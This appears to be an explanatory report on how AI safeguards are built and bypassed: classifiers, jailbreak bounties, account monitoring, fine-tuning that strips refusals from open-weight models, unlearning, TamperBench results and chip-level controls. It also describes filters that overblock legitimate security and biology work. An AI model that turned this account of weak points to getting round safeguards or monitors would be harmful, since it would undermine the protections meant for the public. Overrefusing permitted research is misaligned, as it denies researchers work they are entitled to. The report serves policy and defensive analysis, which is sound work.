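# Technical guardrails in AI models and chips, and whether they can be enforced

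## What does it mean to build a limit into an AI model or a chip?

A technical safeguard is a measure built into an AI system, or into the hardware that runs it, to stop people from using the system in a forbidden way. Familiar examples are a chatbot's refusal to help build a bomb and the filter that withholds the answer if the chatbot fails to refuse. Many hardware safeguards are still proposals, such as processors that prove which country they are in or that slow down drastically when a permit expires.

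Export policy shows why governments find built-in limits attractive. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and exporters enforce the rule by checking buyers against an official blacklist. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that a smuggler can set up a shell company online within hours or days, while investigators may need years to expose it. The blacklist would matter less if a chip would not run for the wrong owner.

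### Models, weights and chips

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. The model passes text or images through layers of simple connected units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. During training, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the model's output is wrong, so nobody writes the weights by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, the main round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

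All that money buys a file containing the model's weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, which means using the weights to turn a question into an answer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty chip-level control mechanisms. Developers use fine-tuning to make a raw model helpful and to teach it to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. Other people can then use fine-tuning to remove those refusals.

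The developer can keep the file private or publish it. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on servers that the developer controls, and users reach it only through a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that most developers who release weights withhold the training data or code, so "open source" is usually too broad a term for these models. The distinction between hosted and open-weight models is slightly less clear when a developer lets customers fine-tune a hosted model through the service, but the weights still stay on the developer's servers.

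Open-weight models are close behind hosted ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimates that the lag in cybersecurity is six to seven months. On those figures, an ability that a hosted model offers today behind its developer's safeguards will probably be available for download within a year.

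All of these models run on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Each chip carries firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. On Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, the manufacturer fuses cryptographic keys into the silicon, and at start-up the chip accepts only firmware with a valid signature. Many of the limits proposed for chips depend on this check, because without it an owner could load a version of the firmware that lacked the limit.

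### Three places for a limit

Developers can build a limit into a model's weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Anyone who copies the weights copies these limits too.

A limit can also be built into the service around the model. Hosted models usually come with classifiers, separate programs that read what goes into or comes out of the model and block forbidden content. The developer may also check who its customers are, watch accounts for signs of misuse and close the offending ones. These safeguards are not part of the model, so people who download it don't get them.

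The remaining place to build in a limit is the chip. Such a limit is usually called a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a security or governance function that relies on features of the chip. Consumer electronics have used these mechanisms for years. CNAS gives the examples of the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised applications, and video games that use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. The two most common proposals for AI chips are location verification and operating licences. Location verification times a chip's replies to servers in known places to calculate the farthest it could be from them. An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, and without it the chip would run slowly or not at all.

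There is good reason to separate hardware checks from the other monitoring around a model in use, although Bengio and colleagues group them together. The company that designs the chip is usually not the company that runs the model, and the two may answer to different governments.

### One request, followed through

Suppose somebody asks a model for help breaking into a hospital's computer network.

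If the model is hosted, the request arrives at the developer's servers, where a classifier may block it before the model processes it. If it gets through, refusal training may lead the model to decline. If the model answers anyway, another classifier can hold the answer back, and the developer may close the user's account for the attempt. If some phrasing gets past every layer, the developer can still change the service for all users at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving a different kind of failure. After outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Because the developer can act at each of these points, a government that wanted the request stopped would know which company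 to contact.

Suppose the same person now downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. The user can leave off any filter the developer published with it, and the developer has no account to close. The only remaining safeguards are those the developer put into the weights. The user can remove these by fine-tuning the model or, more easily, look for a copy from which somebody else has already removed them. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A site that distributes model files, such as Hugging Face, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to many casual users, but it doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. OpenAI therefore cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, the way it could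 withdraw its GPT-4o update.

If the person rents computing power instead of owning it, the cloud company can suspend the account, provided it finds out what the account is being used for.

Finally, the downloaded model might run on a data-centre chip with usage controls. The chip's arithmetic looks much the same for a burglar's question as for a pupil's homework, so the controls check coarser things, such as whether the chip has a valid licence, where it is, or how much computing it has done. In one scheme that Ansari summarises, a chip would drop to 1 per cent of its performance once its licence ran out. The licence issuer could stop this person from running any large model on that chip, but could not block this request and allow the next. Filtering individual requests would require somebody to inspect the user's code or data, which most proposals for chip controls try hard to avoid.

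The controls would apply to only a small fraction of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes aiming them at the handful of companies that train the most capable models, typically on more than 100,000 advanced chips. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. A home computer with a gaming card would probably fall outside any such scheme. Chip controls can affect who trains or runs large models, where, and on what scale, but they are poorly suited to stopping a model from answering a single harmful question.

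### When is a limit enforced?

It is more useful to ask whom a limit stops, whether others can detect its removal, and whether anyone can force someone to keep it in place than to treat it as simply present or absent, as developers and politicians both do.

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a safeguard from a model or chip one possesses, and an estimate of it means little unless it specifies the attacker. A filter that stops a casual user may not stop a skilled group, and a chip that stops the skilled group may not stop a state with its own semiconductor laboratories. The better proposals specify the attacker they are designed to resist. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a design for chips that stop working without fresh authorisation, takes as its main adversary a secret non-state project with a budget of about a billion dollars, and treats a state that possesses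 the chips as the more ambitious case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that firmware updates might add operating licences to chips already in use, but rates this as very unlikely to be secure against a state.

Detecting tampering can make up for some weakness in resisting it. The same work suggests pairing firmware licences with security cameras, so that a state might be able to break the lock but could not do so unseen. This property is called tamper evidence, meaning that interference leaves signs an inspector can find. Ansari argues that it is the right standard for chips held by states, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors cannot physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material but have a fair chance of noticing. The analogy doesn't hold for model weights, because inspectors have no site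 to visit when someone alters a copy of an open-weight model on a private machine. Researchers can place identifying marks in a model's weights, but making the marks survive modification remains an open problem, according to Bengio and colleagues.

A hosted model is run by an identifiable company that can be made to keep the limit, and legislators have begun to regulate such companies. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. A bill in Congress would go further and require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

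A government can put demands on the developer of an open-weight model up to the day of release. After that, the developer can publish a fix, but it works only for those who choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives this as a reason why such models need a different margin of safety. Licence terms do not help much either. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence expressly forbade it.

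Chips look better on this count because few firms make them. O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines needed to manufacture them. A government with authority over one of these firms could get a limit built into most of the world's supply of chips. But Ansari expects many of the countries that buy the chips to refuse a switch under foreign control.

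### Why possession matters most

How well a limit built into a model holds depends largely on who has the weights. Anyone who has them can change them, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. A developer who releases the weights can only hope to make this harder. Hosting the model instead keeps the weights away from users, but the developer can still loosen the limits at any time, and they last only as long as nobody steals the weights.

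Chips are also in their owners' hands, and the security features that manufacturers sell today were never designed to resist a hostile owner. CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms do not typically protect against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. This is a practical problem because chips often end up with people who should not have them. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

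Still, a laboratory that defeats a chip's controls by physical means has unlocked only that chip and must start again on the next, whereas a person who strips the safeguards from a model can post the result for everyone to use. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to physically alter thousands of chips. The need to attack each chip separately is probably the best argument for putting limits into hardware, but it holds only while physical attacks are the easiest ones available. A flaw in the firmware or the licence scheme, or a backdoor inserted at the factory, would work on every chip of the same design.

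### Four stages of maturity

Writing on this subject often describes existing and proposed guardrails in the same way. A four-stage scale helps distinguish them: idea, prototype, deployed, and required by law.

A safeguard is an "idea" if nobody has built a working version, as with the proposal that a large training run should start only after several governments have signed for it cryptographically. It is a "prototype" if somebody has built and tested it. One prototype is software that tells AI training apart from other work in a data centre. It was right 95 per cent of the time across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. A safeguard is "deployed" if it works in products people use, as classifiers do around hosted models and signed firmware does on the H100. It is "required by law" if a legal duty to have it is in force; a bill does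 not count.

The first three stages condense Ansari's scale, which runs from speculative to currently deployable and considers only engineering. Ansari sometimes gives one mechanism two ratings, a practice worth copying. Attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it runs, is nearly ready for ordinary commercial use but is still a research problem if the chip's owner is a hostile state.

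Lawmakers also sometimes try to require a technical limit before the industry agrees that it is feasible. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while one of the bill's sponsors says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

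## How well do safeguards hold when the developer runs the model itself?

Specialists now need hours to defeat the best layered safeguards around hosted models, compared with minutes for earlier ones, but none has proved unbreakable. The strictest safeguards also block many biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work closely resembles the misuse they are meant to stop.

### Refusal training

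In refusal training, the innermost layer, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. The model then tends to decline similar requests that were not among the examples. But it has no list of forbidden subjects to check, so it may answer a harmful request phrased unlike any of the examples, a weakness that jailbreaks exploit.

Refusal training alone does badly against people who are trying to get around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a model without classifiers on a set of jailbreak attempts related to chemical weapons, and the model refused only 14 per cent of them. It would presumably refuse a far larger share of direct requests, but anyone determined to misuse a model will eventually try jailbreaks.

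### Classifiers on the way in and the way out

With classifiers added, the system refused more than 95 per cent of the same attempts. Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, begin with a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block, which they call a constitution. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry but block explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes large numbers of allowed and blocked questions and answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these to add variety, mix in machine-generated jailbreak attempts, and train two classifiers on the result. If a new danger appears, they can rewrite the rules and generate new training data.

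The classifier for answers estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, updating its score with every word fragment the model produces, and stops the output once the score passes a threshold. Users can therefore see answers appear word by word instead of waiting for a check at the end.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most questions in a field, and use it to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours, and at least 3,000. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, although attackers did obtain some harmful information. One apparent success came from a software error that let a little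 more text through after the classifier had triggered.

That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be a usable product. The 95 per cent figure belongs to a later version, which the researchers tested automatically. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The later version's refusal rate was tolerable, but the thousands of hours of human attack were on the prototype.

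*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks on the 2025 design, which exposed a weakness. One classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer, so an exchange could pass if each half looked harmless on its own. Jailbreaks of this kind also leave the attacker with a noticeably worse model. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one jailbreak and 32 per cent with another. The gap between those two scores suggests, though, that a patient attacker could find a method that does less damage.

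To fix this, the researchers used an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It needed 50% more compute than the old pair, so they put a lighter screen in front of it. In the final version, the screen is a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes thousands of internal values for each word fragment. The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability of harm. In training, the researchers average the sums over 16 consecutive fragments so that one odd word does not trigger the probe. The model computes the internal values anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute.

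If the probe's score is high, a full classifier examines the exchange, and the system decides on a weighted average of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier). About 5.5 per cent of traffic reaches the classifier. The probe can be very sensitive because a false alarm leads only to another check. The probe and classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so the average catches more than either does alone.

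Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties for breaking four versions. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Serious jailbreaks found | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
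| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in cost. Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 design added roughly a quarter to the cost of running a model. The final version adds less than 1 per cent, so a developer can hardly reject it as too expensive.

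The gain in strength is less certain. In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, participants found one serious jailbreak and no method that worked on all eight questions. One jailbreak is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the final version were exactly as weak as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks, but there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of seeing one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, with a lot of effort and some automated tools. They compare their 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent of 2025, but their own rebuilt copy of the older design already refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of that improvement came before the new architecture.

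### Hours of expert time

A count of jailbreaks per thousand attempts depends on who is trying. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its own specialists need to break a system, which is easier to interpret. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives times for this sort of comparison of 10 minutes for an earlier model and 7 hours for a later one.

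The improvement is limited to a few subjects. Davies reports that specialists needed about five hours to get past safeguards on biological misuse, but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have concentrated on the few subjects that worry them most, so a model can look very strong in its developer's safety documents and still produce abuse on request the day it comes out. Companies also differ. Davies says the specialists needed about half an hour for some of the latest models and about five hours for others.

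In the institute's data, a model's general ability is weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks, with test scores accounting for only about a tenth of the variation. That resistance comes from deliberate engineering, which any developer could do, but nothing ensures that they will.

The specialists broke every system they tested. Seven hours of work will deter someone with a passing bad idea, but a criminal group or a government laboratory can easily assign an employee to it for a day. The seven hours also cover only the search for a working method. Once someone has found one, using it again takes almost no time until the developer notices and fixes the gap.

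### Why the developer also watches accounts

On a large service, even a low error rate can block many harmless requests. If a service handles 100 million requests a day and its filter wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of them, that is 100,000 requests a day.

The filter that Sharma and colleagues tested stopped roughly 95 per cent of attempts. If attempts are independent, a filter with that success rate has about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95^100) of stopping 100 in a row, so an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 99.4 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

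Real attempts are not independent. The same classifier reads them all, so repeating a method will probably give the same result. In the extreme case, 5 per cent of methods always succeed and the rest always fail. Someone who sends one method 100 times then has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while someone who tries 100 unrelated methods has a chance of about 99.4 per cent. Attackers also learn from each refusal what to change, and they share the methods that work.

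This gives developers a reason to judge the account as well as the request. If the developer closes an account after its third blocked attempt, the attacker's chance of getting anything through falls from 99.4 per cent to 14 per cent, because one of the first three tries has to work. This again makes the simple assumption that attempts are independent. An attacker who could open fresh accounts would need about seven on average. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, and some people will make the effort. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026), Anthropic described at least five cases in which suspected bad actors got round the controls that keep users in certain regions from using Claude.

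Monitoring can also catch misuse that filters on single exchanges miss, such as a harmful project split into many innocent-looking requests. The developer has to store traffic to find such projects. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began requiring that all traffic to models of that class be stored for 30 days, including business customers' data. It promised to log every time a person views the data and not to train new models on it. Customers with confidential material still have to let a copy be stored, which they might otherwise have refused.

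Automatic bans would be harsh without some human review. If 0.1 per cent of harmless requests were wrongly blocked, a person who sends 50 a day would get a strike about every 20 days, and a three-strike rule would ban them in about two months. Someone who works on viruses would be banned much sooner, because wrongful blocks mostly affect people whose work is close to the forbidden subject.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

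If the developer knows who a user is, it can loosen the filters for that user and keep them tight for everyone else. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and both are the same underlying model, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a legitimate use in either field can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs. Security teams can apply in the same way for advanced cyber capabilities on cheaper models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

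R&D World reported that the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, even had identical weights. If so, the public and restricted versions differ only in the service around the model, which includes the classifiers and the check on who is asking. Anthropic could then move a customer from one tier to the other without retraining, and a thief who copied the public model's weights would also have the restricted model.

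When a classifier flags a request to one of the Fable models, the service usually passes it to a weaker model instead of refusing it, and informs the user. At the June launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8. A chemist whose question is flagged by mistake can therefore still get an answer, though a less expert one.

Anthropic made an exception to this openness. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted the company's launch statement that Fable 5 would also have safeguards, invisible to users, against its use in developing competing models. The service would make answers less effective instead of switching models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Hidden safeguards are harder to probe because an attacker gets no refusal to learn from. But a user caught by mistake has no way to complain,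 and nobody outside the company can count the mistakes.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with good test results. Outside attackers had spent more than 1,000 hours on it in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. One of Anthropic's testing partners sent it harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But Anthropic also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short testing period.

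Three days later the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended everyone's access until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. In an opinion piece, *AI is already too powerful*, the California congressman Lieu (2026) wrote that the government had found the guardrails "insufficient to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents".

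Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique had exposed nothing dangerous. When it gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic said it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as a "safety margin" around the harmful ones, and that the technique had got only requests within this margin past the classifiers. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more ordinary coding and debugging.

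The two sides were partly answering different questions. Amazon's researchers showed that a user could bypass a limit Anthropic had set, and Anthropic does not deny it. Whether that mattered depends on what the model then provided. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a strong argument on this point, though Anthropic is also the party with the most to lose. The episode also shows that the launch tests, which recorded no failures against 30 known techniques, revealed little about how the safeguards would hold against a new one.

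There was no agreed scale for judging how bad a jailbreak is, which made the dispute worse. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they make possible, how much skill they take to use, and how easily others could find them. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these.

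### What the safety margin costs, and whom

When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers intervened in just under 5 per cent of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent of requests reported by Cunningham and colleagues, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects. Even so, it is much more interference than any of the company's earlier figures would suggest.

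Security researchers immediately noticed the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and complained about them online and to the American site TechCrunch, as Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian-language *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team found that Fable refused anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another veteran of the field, said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user moved to the weaker model, and guessed that the filter worked by keywords. The guess is probably wrong, since Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems trained on examples, but a user could not tell the difference.

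A filter that blocks most security work does more than inconvenience defenders, who must find flaws, as attackers do, before they can repair them. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that when the government ordered the models withdrawn entirely, about 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the decision, arguing that it disarmed defenders. Their letter was about the ban, not the filters, but a filter that blocks most security work has a similar, milder effect.

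Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people in other fields could use the model while the company worked on a more precise filter. Such a filter is hard to build because beneficial research can involve dangerous organisms or toxins. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which by August had cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. The change mostly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet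 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Those researchers now depend on the verification programmes. A large company or university can probably pass the vetting, but it will be harder for a student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory abroad. In September, R&D World described the life-sciences programme as open by invitation to selected US organisations. Anthropic has since expanded both programmes.

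The broad block is easier to defend in biology than in security. A single successful biological attack could kill a great many people, and Anthropic found in its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. That risk justifies inconveniencing virologists for a few months, provided it really is a few months. In security, Anthropic's best argument in the Fable 5 dispute also counts against its own filter. If a small, cheap model can write the same exploit, blocking Fable 5 from writing it provides very little protection and hinders defenders every day. The case for blocking is much stronger for long, complicated attacks that only the strongest models can carry out.

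The trade-off is at least improving. Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If both statements hold, more than half of what the earlier filter blocked did not need blocking. The 55 per cent figure does not show how many of the remaining blocks fall on working scientists and how many on people with bad intentions. A regulator would need both numbers to judge whether the margin is too wide.

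## Can safeguards survive once anyone can download the model?

Nobody has yet shown that safeguards can survive a person who sets out to remove them. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded model has only the protections the developer trained into its weights. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), a theoretical study of defences, states that no known method definitively prevents people from training open weights for harmful purposes. Researchers mostly have the more modest aim of making removal slow, expensive or damaging to the model.

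Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit.

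### Why further training undoes refusals

A model picks up most of its knowledge in the first, very long round of training. Refusal training comes later, uses far less data, and changes how the model responds to a request without erasing what it has learned. A model that declines to explain a nerve agent may still have the chemistry in its weights. Someone who wants the answer then only needs to change the model's tendency to decline, which usually takes very little training.

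Developers also cannot lock a model's safety training separately, because refusal training and the fine-tuning that removes refusals adjust the same weights, a little at each step. Researchers usually measure a defence's strength by the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for ordinary purposes, and they warn that standard tests often miss the change. A firm that adapts a model to its customer correspondence could make it less cautious without knowing.

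### Defences built into the weights

One way to prepare a model for tampering is to simulate the tampering during training. The best-known method of this kind is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy to misbehave, and measures how much harmful behaviour has come back. The developer then adjusts the original so that the next tampered copy will misbehave less, and repeats this many times. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

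H(A(θ)) + λ·U(θ)

where A(θ) stands for the weights after simulated tampering, H for the harm the tampered model does, and U for the ordinary ability the original has lost. The number λ sets how much the developer cares about keeping the model useful. The promise is a model that still refuses after somebody has tried to retrain it. The weakness is that the developer has to choose A in advance. Casper and colleagues note that methods like this have each trained against a narrow class of tampering, and that defences which hold against one kind can fail against another.

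Unlearning is more ambitious, because it tries to remove the dangerous knowledge itself from a finished model. Some methods delete selected weights, and others add noise to the model's internal values when a forbidden subject comes up. If the knowledge were really gone, an attacker would have to teach the model the subject from the beginning, which takes data and expertise. But testers have brought back supposedly unlearned abilities within dozens of training steps, which suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removing it. A model can therefore fail every question about a subject even when the knowledge is easy to restore. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the same general point in its title.

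Casper and colleagues suggest that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply from a finished model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the state of the art for models that people will modify is to choose the training data carefully so that the model never learns the material. Other researchers have tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures, but so far this information doesn't carry over reliably to related questions, and it can disrupt the model's other knowledge.

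Another group of defences leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make fine-tuning slow or unstable. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* frames the goal as raising the number of steps needed to fine-tune a model for harm without reducing its original performance. Standard optimisation theory explains how this could work. Each training step moves the weights slightly downhill on an error surface. If the surface is very steep in one direction, the steps must be small to avoid overshooting, and small steps make slow progress in directions where the surface is almost flat. For a simple bowl-shaped surface, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. A defence that raised this ratio from 100 to 10,000 without changing the model's answers would make basic fine-tuning take about a hundred times as long.

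That calculation assumes a particular training method, but whoever has the weights can choose another. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* finds that earlier defences of this type lack theoretical grounding and fail under systematic testing. The paper leaves out attackers who can afford to train their own model or to copy a model's abilities into a new one. This is reasonable, since they don't need to break the defence, but they include the best-funded attackers.

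Later work has generally found published defences weaker than claimed. Papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred.

Even thousands of tampering steps may be a low barrier. Casper and colleagues estimate that a run of that length might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that made a $30 run a hundred times as expensive would raise the price to $3,000, which would deter a casual attacker but hardly a criminal group. Collecting suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing, but nobody knows how much bigger.

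### TamperBench

It was hard to say which of these defences worked best, because their inventors had tested them differently. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, compared the tests behind four well-known defences. None of the three safety tests they looked for had been used by more than one of the four teams. The teams had also assumed different attackers and measured lost ability differently. A defence could look strong just because its inventors had tried only a weak attack with badly chosen settings.

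TamperBench puts models through a common set of tests. Its main experiment covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened with different defences.

The researchers tampered with each model in nine ways. Two fine-tuned it on harmless data, to imitate accidents. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data in various forms, and the last changed its internal values while it was running, without changing its weights.

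They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They measured ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

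The limit on lost ability matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. When the researchers dropped the limit, the MMLU-Pro score of one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent. A model that damaged may comply with any request, but its answers are of little use to a criminal.

All 21 models could be tampered with in at least one way that pushed their harm scores above 0.74 while leaving their abilities mostly intact. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most damaging kind of tampering, which trains a model to comply with jailbreaks, averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.81 to 0.82, so an attacker would gain little from the jailbreak method. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also raised the scores, but by less.

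Only two of the five hardened models did noticeably better than the original on any measure. One used CRL, a defence that trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless content far apart. After harmless fine-tuning, that model's average harm score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but both averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering.

The other was TAR, which lowered the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before anyone had tampered with it, the TAR model scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient marking raised the score only to 24 per cent. The paper that introduced TAR had reported a drop from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent on an older test.

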